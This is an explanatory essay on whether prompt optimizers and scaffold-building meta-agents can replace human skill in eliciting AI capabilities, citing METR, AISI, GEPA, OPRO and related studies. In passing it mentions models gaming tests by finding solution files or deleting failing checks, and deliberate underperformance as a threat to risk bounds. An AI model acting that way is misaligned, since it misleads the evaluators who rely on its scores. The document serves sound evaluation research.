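# Automated Elicitation: Can Prompt Optimizers, Scaffold-Building Agents and Red-Teaming Models Replace Human Skill?

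## Elicitation and the skill it takes

Elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can, or to show the full range of behavior it is capable of. A language model's answer depends heavily on how the model is prompted and set up. A model that fails a programming problem in a single reply may solve it once it can run its code, read the error message and try again. Testers therefore need a good setup before they can measure what a model can do.

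The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan or to split up a task, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, drawing several answers and keeping the best, having copies of the model criticize each other, and placing the model in a scaffold. A scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and control logic around a model that let it act as an agent (many papers from 2026 call it a harness). AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

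The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. The insider gap is the difference between what a developer's own staff and an outside tester can elicit from the same model. The insider gap matters because neither group is ideal for the job. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford policy memo, points to the conflict of interest when companies assess their own models and to the information and skill that evaluation requires.

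Let $V(c)$ be the target model's expected score on a fixed set of tasks under configuration $c$, which specifies the prompt, tools, scaffold and computing budget, and let $V^*$ be the best score any configuration would reach. A tester who settles on $c$ leaves an elicitation gap of $V^* - V(c)$, which can't be measured directly because nobody observes $V^*$. The insider gap, $V(c_{\text{insider}}) - V(c_{\text{outsider}})$, can be measured by giving both parties the same model and tasks. It can be zero while the elicitation gap is large, if both parties have missed the same technique.

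### Why a score is a lower bound

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have set it up badly, and the score is the same either way. A real success does show that the model has the ability, so tests give only a lower bound on ability, a point Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes as widely accepted in the field. But models sometimes find a solution file left in the test environment or delete the check that their code is failing, and a score that counts these as successes can overstate ability.

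A test with too small a computing budget can greatly understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the length of cyber task that models complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), the best models managed tasks of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate for the same models rose to 14 hours. On one simulated network attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens available. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that fixed-budget tests can understate newer models by more than older ones, so a cap that was harmless two years ago may substantially lower scores today. More compute doesn't help on every task,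 and on a set of healthcare questions AISI saw every model's score level off within the usual budget.

Underestimating a model matters most when a score decides whether the model counts as dangerous. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can carry out a certain kind of attack. If a test underestimates the model, the developer releases it without those safeguards, and then someone with more patience or better tools finds the ability. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can take them back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer should publish its capability results explicitly as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions, so that others know what it did and did not try.

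A risk assessor, however, wants an upper bound on the damage a model will do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* (Clymer, 2025) examines when elicitation results can support one. For human misuse, the testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, and the bound holds only if the testers are at least as capable as those people. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, and its members are probably more skilled, so the terrorists probably cannot elicit anything the team cannot. The same team could not match the whole open-source community. The argument therefore depends on comparing labor and skill, and on assuming that the model is not deliberately underperforming, which needs separate treatment. If much of the skill is inside the companies that build the models, an outside tester's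 failure to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### METR's measurement of 2024

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published an early attempt to measure elicitation. Its researchers assembled 195 tasks in twelve families, including repairing a misbehaving server, copying a simple web game, answering hard science questions with a browser and breaking into two easy practice machines. They ran a series of agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, giving them up to 500,000 tokens per task.

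The series began with GPT-4's base model, which had not yet had any post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks (±2) in a basic scaffold that let it run commands. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30 percent (±6) in the same scaffold. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

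METR then tried to do better from the outside. It switched to OpenAI's own message format and function-calling syntax, reworked the prompts, and added tools for browsing, file editing, images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The success rate rose from 30 to 38 percent (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant. Two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold on the same model.

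The 26- and 8-point figures suggest that an outsider who receives a competently post-trained model has already received a large part of the elicitation. They don't measure the gap between insiders and outsiders, because every outside tester starts from OpenAI's post-training and nobody at OpenAI built a competing scaffold for the finished GPT-4. METR tentatively drew a similar conclusion about the value of post-training. It had spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, which probably inflated the 26 points, and it could fine-tune the finished model (train it a little further) only through OpenAI's restricted service, which may have lowered the 8. It expected "substantial headroom to remain."

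Later work sometimes overstates this result. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR as showing that elicitation makes much more difference than model version. In METR's data, post-training gains were roughly equal to one model generation, and scaffolding gains were too small to distinguish from noise. METR's agents also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas around 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite are now solved only after 10 million tokens or more. The modest return METR saw on extra effort therefore applies to GPT-4 and should not be assumed to hold for current models.

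### The parts of the skill

AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. "Craft" is probably accurate, but it is hard to test whether software can replace a whole craft. It is easier to divide the craft into parts, automate one while a person does the rest, and measure how the score changes.

1. Wording prompts. This covers removing ambiguity from the instructions, matching the format the model expects, and stating facts it lacks. METR's elicitation guidelines, also from 2024, mention the current date and how the tools work.

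2. Building tools and control loops. Someone has to write the scaffold: which tools the model gets, what it sees of their output, what happens when a long task overflows the amount of text it can read at once. Small mistakes are expensive here. METR gives the example of agent code that accidentally cuts off the task description.

3. Reading transcripts to tell a fixable failure from a real limit. A transcript is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did. METR's guidelines call a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and a simple fix would work on nearly any task, as when the model refuses on ethical grounds, or submits an answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. They call it "real" if no obvious fix exists, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. In between lie tradeoffs, where a cure for one task would hurt on others: an agent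 that checks every step may run out of budget. The label decides the treatment. Testers may repair a spurious failure even during the final test, or count the run as a success, while a real failure that survives honest effort on the practice tasks has to stand. METR called these categories reasoned guesses and had not tested them experimentally. Still, some such judgment is unavoidable, since, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* observes, a pass rate by itself contains no information about whether more engineering would have solved more tasks.

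4. Choosing tasks and scorers. A scorer is whatever turns an output into a number: a unit test, an answer key, a rubric or a judge model. The tasks must resemble the ability in question, and the scorer must recognize a good answer. Mahran proves a limit of this kind. An evaluator that cannot tell two cases apart must apply the same standard to both, so a pass certifies only the distinctions the evaluator can draw, and eliciting the examined model harder does not raise that limit.

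5. Deciding when to stop. METR's rule was to fix every spurious failure on the practice tasks and then continue until either all the major kinds of failure had been dealt with, or the five most important had and new kinds kept appearing. AISI is working toward what it calls minimum informative budgets, found by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks as compute grows.

6. Knowing how the developer trained the model. A tester who knows which tool format the model practiced on, or which requests it learned to refuse, can skip a lot of trial and error. Some of this is in public documentation. The rest comes with privileged access.

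Outside the specialist institutes, evaluators often don't report even the basic parts of elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2 percent of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on. They did not rerun the tests, so it is unknown how many of the conclusions would change.

### The search loop

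Most of this work is trial and error, which a program can do. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, treats manual and automated prompt revision as interchangeable in its guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators can revise prompts by hand or have a language model do it.

The automated methods differ in what they search over. It may be a prompt, the code of a scaffold, a message meant to make the model break its rules, or a simulated situation meant to bring out some tendency. The loop underneath is the same. An optimizer, which is a program or another model, proposes a candidate. The target model runs with that candidate on a set of tasks. A scorer grades the outputs. The optimizer keeps the better candidates, often together with a record of what went wrong, and uses them to propose the next ones. This repeats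 until the budget runs out. In symbols, after trying candidates $c_1, \dots, c_n$ on a search set $D$, the loop returns

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c_i} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} s\big(x, M(c_i, x)\big),$$

where $M(c_i, x)$ is the target model's output on task $x$ under candidate $c_i$, and $s$ is the scorer. So the loop needs five inputs: an optimizer, a target model, a scorer, a search set and a budget.

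The winning score on the search set tends to overestimate $V(\hat{c})$, because the loop selects for luck as well as quality. If twenty prompts each have a true success rate of 50 percent and each is tried on 50 tasks, the standard error of each measured rate is about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will on average appear to score about 63 percent, even though its true rate is still 50 percent. Testers therefore measure the winner again on a held-out set of tasks the optimizer never saw. NAAIMES calls failing to separate tuning tasks from held-out tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final measurement. Human testers make the same mistake when they tune on the tasks they report, but a program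 that tries hundreds of candidates overnight makes it faster.

### Two claims about automation

On one view, the loop lets people buy elicitation skill. An outside tester with ordinary access to a model, a benchmark with an answer key and enough money could run the search and match what would otherwise have taken an experienced engineer weeks, or might even do better. Clymer notes that the best strategies for a model can be hard for people to guess. For example, on a set of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An optimizer that selects strategies by their results can find ones that people would find unnatural. If this view is right, the insider gap is mostly a difference in labor, which is getting cheaper.

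The rival view is that automation moves the skill into configuring the loop. The optimizer words the prompts and writes the scaffolds, but someone still has to provide the scorer, the search set and the budget, and choosing them well covers the fourth and fifth items in the list above. A model can also read the transcripts, though someone has to check that it reads them correctly. Thomson's *Prism* describes a system of AI agents that investigate how evaluations behave, for instance whether some feature of the setting changes a model's conduct. The agents work within structural constraints meant to keep the investigation rigorous, and they can draw on reference material on evaluation science. On the rival view, the expertise has moved into those constraints and that material.

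If elicitation skill can be bought, teams with different levels of experience should get similar held-out scores when they run the same optimizer on the same model with the same budget, and those scores should be close to what the developer's own staff get. If the skill has instead moved into configuring the optimization loop, scores should depend on who configured it, and spending more on a loop with a badly chosen scorer should improve scores very little.

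## Automatic prompt optimization

A prompt optimizer automates the most familiar part of elicitation, the wording of the instructions. The tester fixes the tools, the scaffold and the computing budget, and a program searches for the prompt that gives the target model the highest average score over the search tasks. There are too many possible prompts to try them all. Outside testers can usually only send the model text and receive text back, so they cannot use methods that use the model's weights to compute changes to the prompt. Testing each candidate prompt requires one run of the target model per search task.

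Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects that are hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prompted Google's PaLM 2-L with several openings on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8 percent and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 percent. A sentence combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step," scored 49.4 percent.

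### Proposing and ranking

The early optimizers had a language model write candidate prompts and then ranked them by score. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction could have produced those outputs. APE runs every proposed instruction on a small random subset of the search tasks, drops the low scorers, and tests the rest further. Zhou and colleagues also tried asking the model for variations on the best candidates, but the top prompt tended to stay the same, so they left that step out by default.

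Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 short language tasks, such as finding rhymes, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the target. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24. The interquartile mean, an average that ignores the top and bottom quarters, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the humans. Zhou and colleagues call these humans prompt engineers in one place and annotators in another, so the comparison may not have involved specialists. Their definition of prompt engineering also leaves out tools and chains of model calls, which make up much of elicitation today. The result covers short instructions for short tasks, where automated search could match people by 2022.

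In OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, the optimizer model is given earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with a few sample tasks. At each step it writes eight new prompts, and the program scores them and adds them to the list, for up to 200 steps. On GSM8K it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which scored 80.2 percent. The score history made a large difference. When the optimizer model had to write 50 prompts at once, none beat the starting sentence, which scored 60.8 percent on the test tasks. With the history, it took only a few steps to find "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3 percent.

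Yang and colleagues also showed the optimizer model the tasks that the target model had got wrong, but this made little difference. They concluded that the optimizer model could not work out from the error cases alone why the answers were wrong. Later methods are based on the opposite assumption, that a model can learn from reading failures.

### Why the winning score is too high

In the earlier example, the best of twenty equally good prompts appeared to score about 63 percent instead of 50. The largest of twenty independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, and with 50 tasks per prompt the standard error is about 7.1 points, which gives $0.5 + 1.87 \times 0.071 \approx 0.63$. The apparent score rises to about 68 percent with 100 candidates and 50 tasks, and falls to about 57 percent with 20 candidates and 200 tasks.

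In practice all the candidates face the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If any two candidates' errors have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the winner's score is still inflated, but it appears to be 59 percent instead of 63.

Real searches can be more prone to this error than the example with twenty equal prompts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, Yang and colleagues used a fifth of each task's examples for the search, typically about 50, and OPRO's default settings allow up to 1,600 candidates. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 percent higher on the search examples than on the test examples. The team still ran searches without a separate validation set because, in their trials, the validation score rose and fell with the search score. Using the search score to choose a prompt is therefore reasonable, and in the earlier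 example choosing by luck did no harm because all twenty prompts were equally good. But reporting that score overstates the chosen prompt's accuracy.

The winning prompt's expected score on held-out tasks is its true 50 percent, because those tasks played no part in choosing it. The estimate is still noisy, with a 95 percent interval of about 14 points either way for 50 held-out tasks. If a tester then runs the ten best prompts on the held-out set and reports the highest score, that score will again tend to be too high, because the held-out tasks were used to choose the prompt.

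### Tuning instructions and examples together

APE and OPRO tune a single prompt, but many systems call a model several times, for instance to write a search query, read the results, write a second query and then answer. Each call has its own prompt, and the score usually depends only on the final answer, so a failure does not show which prompt caused it. In DSPy, a programming framework, the developer writes the sequence of calls as a program and an optimizer writes the prompts, roughly as a compiler generates machine instructions.

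*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the best-known optimizer for DSPy. MIPRO tunes the instruction for each call together with the worked examples in the prompt.

1. MIPRO runs the program on search tasks and keeps the runs whose final answer scores well. The input and output of every call in those runs become candidate worked examples. MIPRO assumes that a run with a good final answer also had sound intermediate steps.
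2. A second model writes several candidate instructions for each call. It sees a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the successful runs.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the score from the combination of instructions and examples. MIPRO uses it to pick promising combinations, tries them on small batches, periodically tests the best on the full search set, and returns the highest scorer among those.

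The statistical model is needed because the combinations multiply. A program with three calls, each with ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of examples, has a million versions. With Llama 3 8B as the model, MIPRO beat the other optimizers on five of seven programs, with accuracy up to 13 percent higher. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that the worked examples were often essential for the largest gains, while instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules.

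The way MIPRO collects worked examples is a weakness for capability testing. It takes them from runs in which the model already succeeded, so it gets none from a task the model never solves, and the most serious dangerous-capability tasks may be of that kind. MIPRO also writes all its instructions before the search begins, so the search can choose among them but can't improve them based on what failed.

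### Learning from failed transcripts

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) rewrites prompts after reading failures. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the following loop.

1. Split the search tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. Start a pool that contains only the starting prompts, and score them on the selection set.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its prompts to revise, taking the prompts in rotation.
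3. Run the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks. Save the transcripts, the scores, and any text the scorer produced along the way, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed rubric items.
4. Give a language model the current prompt and all of this material, and have it work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. If the score hasn't improved, discard it. If it has, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
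6. Return to step 2 until the budget is spent, then output the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name comes from the rule for picking a candidate in step 2. GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts on each task instead of always revising the current best prompt, which tends to keep the search stuck on one idea. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every task and better on task 3. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. B has a poor average, but a later revision may build on whatever makes it work on task 4. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always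 revising the best candidate.

The resulting prompts are long and specific. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, the starting prompt for the second search was one line naming the input and output fields. GEPA replaced it with an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and an instruction to look for the missing document instead of rephrasing the question. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is about the population of a whole region and the first search found only a small parish, so the next query should name the region.

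Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other prompt optimizers and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks covering question answering, fact checking, instruction following, privacy and mathematics. MIPROv2 is a later version of MIPRO, and TextGrad revises prompts using written criticism.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
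|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not run |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not run | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO, the reinforcement learning baseline, used 24,000 runs per benchmark, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO won on one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, by 38 percent to 32, a gap of about two problems out of 30. GEPA's advantage over reinforcement learning looks real but depends on a baseline that was sometimes weak. On the instruction-following benchmark, for example, GRPO left the model slightly worse than before training.

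The starting prompts were simple and no human expert took part, so the table is good evidence that GEPA beats other software but weak evidence about how it compares with a skilled person.

The results also seem to depend on who sets up the loop. The "merging" variant, which combines prompts from different branches of the search, helped GPT-4.1 Mini but hurt Qwen3 8B, whose instruction-following score fell to 28.2, below the starting prompt's 36.9. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to using the same settings for both models, and someone with experience might have chosen different settings for each.

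### How much the optimizer has to see

GEPA depends on rich feedback, which someone has to set up. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for a specialized AMD processor and was scored on how much of the chip's vector hardware the code used. It averaged 4.3 percent with up to ten attempts guided by error messages, and GEPA raised this to 30.5 percent. But the feedback function in these experiments used each error message to look up relevant passages in technical manuals, so a person had already decided which manuals the optimizer would need.

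In the same experiment, Agrawal and colleagues deliberately let GEPA tune on the tasks used to judge it. This can be legitimate in a capability test, because a fast, working program shows that the model can produce one, however the prompt was found. But the average is weak evidence of how the model would do on new tasks with the same prompt.

At the other extreme, the optimizer may get only a single score per prompt, with no transcripts or results for individual tasks. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, called ReElicit. It was designed for deployed products, where the only measure may be overall user satisfaction, but an outside tester would be in the same position if a developer ran a confidential test and disclosed only the total score. In ReElicit, a language model reviews the prompts tried so far and names a few features that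 might explain their scores, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format. It then rates each prompt on each feature from 0 to 1. A statistical model predicts scores from these ratings and selects a promising combination, and the language model writes a new prompt to match it.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on what the features can cost. If a prompt is within $\delta$ of the best according to the feature-based approximation, its true score is within

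$$\delta + 2BL\eta$$

of the best possible. Here $\eta$ measures how far the chosen features are from ideal ones, and $B$ and $L$ describe how sharply the score can change as the features change. The guarantee assumes that ideal features exist under which similar prompts get similar scores. The GSM8K sentences above are a reason to doubt that this always holds.

ReElicit used 30 evaluations on each of ten tasks and had the best overall results among methods restricted to the same information. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model chosen partly because a stronger one would have scored too close to the maximum.

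### What the optimizer learns

TextGrad and similar methods are modeled on neural network training, in which a program computes a gradient that specifies how to change each parameter to reduce the error. A "textual gradient" is written criticism meant to serve the same purpose. The program asks a model how the answer should change to score better, then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and finally has the model rewrite the prompt.

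In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gradient analogy explains the results. They optimized prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. If criticism works like a gradient, criticism based on wrong answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction. So they replaced the correct answers in the training data with incorrect ones. Accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three task sets.

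The optimizer also ran for 100 steps on 30 training questions. Accuracy on those questions stayed about where it had been after the first ten steps, whereas a network trained that long on so little data would start to memorize it. The optimizer also did not learn the wrong answers when the training answers were consistently wrong. A single request for a better prompt usually worked about as well as the three steps of the analogy, although the full sequence did better on the logic puzzles in one configuration.

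In the main configurations, with 30 trials each, the tests by Melcer and colleagues had about a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect and could have missed smaller ones. Where the program also checked each new prompt on a validation set, they ran only five trials, and the chance of detecting a large effect was about 12 percent. They did not test GEPA, but its reflection step is similar to the single-request version, so its use of transcripts does not prove that it learns much from each individual answer.

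Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly fixes general habits, by telling the model to reason before answering, keep within the length limit and not give up. In METR's terms these are spurious failures, the kind a simple fix removes on nearly any task. A reverse search by Agrawal and colleagues supports this view. They used GEPA to search for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 while still stating the task correctly. It found one that scattered trivia about honey and dolphins among the formatting instructions, and accuracy fell from 76 percent to 10 percent. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer. A tester who looked only at the score could have mistaken this for poor mathematics.

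Some gains come from the scorer rather than the model's ability. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included the rule that every puzzle has a definite answer and the model should never settle for "unknown." The rule is false, since "unknown" is occasionally correct, but it raised the score because the model answered "unknown" far too often. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking" and traced the rule to a critic model that had given a wrong solution. Someone had to read the prompt to find the problem, and a held-out set from the same source would not expose it, because the same answers are common there too.

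### What optimization does to a comparison of models

Evaluators often give every model the same prompt and regard this as fair. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tuning the prompt for each model. They compared five models from 2024, which they had to anonymize, on three public benchmarks and five sets of business tasks from the software company SAP. They tuned the instructions with TextGrad, using GPT-4o to write the criticism.

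Kendall's tau measures how much the ranking changed. It is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the ranking did not change, and −1 means it reversed. The average over the eight task sets was 0.23, which means that, leaving ties aside, nearly four of the ten pairs formed by the five models swapped. Tau varied widely between tasks. It was 0.95 for sorting user requests into three categories and −0.40 for answering questions in the role of a consultant. On GSM8K, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, ahead of one with 123 billion.

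It is unclear how much of this is noise. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization once, and small random differences can reorder models with close scores. Tuning also made some models worse on some tasks. Still, the study establishes that a ranking under one fixed prompt can depend heavily on that prompt. A regulator who ranks models by risk should be wary of such a ranking, particularly if the prompt was developed on one of the models in it.

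The closest thing to a contest between an optimizer and human skill comes from forecasting. In 2025 Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, built a prompt optimizer and compared its prompts with the one Metaculus used in its own forecasting bots. A bot with that Metaculus prompt and OpenAI's o1 model had won a quarterly tournament for AI forecasters. The optimizer used Gemini 2.5 Pro and web research to write 25 prompts, scored them on 112 questions, and then altered and combined the best five to produce new ones, until it had tried 100. Wilson then tested the top prompts on a separate set of 230 questions.

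Most of the questions had not been resolved yet, so Wilson scored each forecast against the Metaculus community's prediction. If the community gives an event probability $c$ and the model gives it $p$, the score is

$$100\,\big[\,c\,(\log_2 p + 1) + (1-c)\,(\log_2(1-p) + 1)\,\big].$$

Answering 50 percent every time scores 0. Matching the community on every test question would have scored 38.8. The ranges in the table are 90 percent confidence intervals.

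| Target model | Metaculus's own prompt | First optimized prompt | Second optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

The improvement was statistically significant for GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, which had done worse than a constant guess of 50 percent. Wilson calls the gain for GPT-4.1 moderate, and the intervals overlap. The hand-written prompt did best for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Many of the generated prompts were clearly worse, and they stayed worse on the test questions.

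Three models are too few to show that stronger models need less tuning, and GEPA's gain was larger on GPT-4.1 Mini than on the weaker Qwen3 8B. The quality of the starting prompt may matter more. GEPA began with simple prompts and gained 10 to 12 points on average, while Wilson began with a prompt that practitioners had already tested in competition. His choice of scorer also limited what his search could find, because a model would have lost points for forecasting better than the community.

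### Moving a prompt to another model

If a prompt tuned on one model works on others, a tester can do the search, which takes many runs, on a cheap model and then run the target model only a few times. That would help outside testers most, because they often have limited access to a new model.

The evidence that optimized prompts transfer between models is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. Scores rose by an average of 9 points, about three quarters of the gain from running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This was more than any of three other optimizers, MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace, achieved by tuning directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. However, about half of the total gain came from one benchmark, which used a question-answering system that runs two searches. The gains on the two mathematics benchmarks were 3 points and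 1 point.

In the forecasting test, the prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 also beat the hand-written prompt on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but did worse than the hand-written prompt on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson tentatively suggests that prompts carry over between models from the same provider. An older result fits this suggestion. Yang and colleagues tested PaLM 2-L on GSM8K with a sentence that APE had found in 2022, and it scored 58.8 percent, 13 points lower than with "Let's think step by step."

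The transfer from Qwen to GPT-4.1 Mini crossed providers, however, so the provider can't be the whole explanation. The prompts' content may also matter. GEPA's search prompt explains the task, and any model doing that task needs to look for the missing document. The forecasting prompts mostly described how to reason, with a lot of arguing for and against each outcome, and a style of reasoning that helps one model may hinder another. None of these studies tested that explanation.

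### Which skills this replaces

Prompt optimizers replace skill at wording prompts more fully than they replace any other skill. A tester who has scored tasks for the optimizer to search on can expect a substantial gain when starting from a plain prompt, even without knowing much about prompting, but may gain nothing when starting from a good hand-written one.

Optimizers also do part of the work of reading transcripts. GEPA's reflection step finds a fault and proposes a repair, as a person does with a spurious failure. It does not establish whether a failure that persists is a real limit. GEPA discards a rewritten prompt that brings no improvement, which leaves open whether a different rewrite would have worked. Search can also partly make up for not knowing how the developer trained the model, because testing different formats can show which one the model handles best.

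People still do the rest. They write the program whose prompts the optimizer tunes, unless they use the more ambitious methods that also rewrite the scaffold. They choose the tasks and the scorer. The puzzle prompt that banned "unknown" shows what can happen when nobody checks what the scorer rewards. People also set the budget, and most of these methods search until it runs out.

Compute may be the biggest obstacle to using these methods on dangerous capabilities, which none of the studies here measured. The studies used short tasks in mathematics, question answering, business software and forecasting, and their strongest targets were models from 2025. GEPA needed about 3,900 runs per benchmark on average with Qwen3 8B. At the 50 million tokens that AISI now allows for a single cyber task, that many runs would take nearly 200 billion tokens. Most of GEPA's runs go to comparing candidates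 on the selection set, so a smaller selection set would reduce the number of runs but make the choice of candidate noisier.

These experiments also don't measure the insider gap. None gave the same optimizer to an experienced team and an inexperienced one, or compared its prompts with those of the target model's developer. The Metaculus prompt came from people who were good at forecasting with AI, but a specialist at the same organization built the optimizer.

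## Agents that build and revise scaffolds

A meta-agent is an AI agent whose task is to write or improve another agent's scaffold. It can change the tools and the control loop, which a prompt optimizer leaves as a person wrote them. It reads the scaffold's source code and the transcripts of failed runs, edits the code, and reruns the target model on the tasks to see whether the score goes up. A meta-agent that did this well would replace much of the human skill needed to build tools and control loops, and some of the skill needed to read transcripts.

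### What a meta-agent can change

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into seven kinds of component. The system prompt gives the model its standing instructions. Each tool has a description, which the model reads, and an implementation, the code that runs when the model calls the tool. Middleware is code that runs between the model's steps, for instance to shorten an overlong history or to make the model check its work when it says it has finished. Long-term memory stores lessons from earlier tasks. Skills are written procedures that the model can look up, and sub-agents are copies of a model that each take on part of a task. Some meta-agents can also rewrite the control flow, meaning how often the scaffold calls the model, in what order, and whether it takes a vote among several answers.

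Lin, Liu and colleagues' system, AHE, started from a scaffold whose only tool ran shell commands. Ten rounds of editing raised GPT-5.4's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. GPT-5.4 was also the meta-agent. To find out where the gain came from, they put the evolved components into the starting scaffold one at a time.

| Evolved component in the starting scaffold | Success rate (%) |
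|---|---|
| None | 69.7 |
| System prompt only | 67.4 |
| Middleware only | 71.9 |
| Tools only | 73.0 |
| Long-term memory only | 75.3 |
| All of them | 77.0 |

The new system prompt lowered the score when used alone, apparently because much of its advice relied on the other components. The best memory had just 12 lessons about awkward cases. Some differences in the table amount to only two or three tasks and may be noise, but the results suggest that searching only over prompts would have missed most of the gain.

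The components also interfered with each other. The three helpful ones raised the score by a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the complete scaffold raised it by only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone reached 63.3 percent and the complete scaffold 53.3 percent. Several components prompted the model to recheck its work before finishing, and on long tasks the repeated checks used up its steps.

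### Earlier steps

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) described an early system for designing agents automatically. According to *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a meta-agent in that system writes code for new agents, drawing on an archive of its earlier discoveries. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own scaffold and tests each change on programming tasks.

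This kind of search was expensive. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of about $22,000 for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The resulting agent solved 53.3 percent of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that an agent must resolve by repairing the code.

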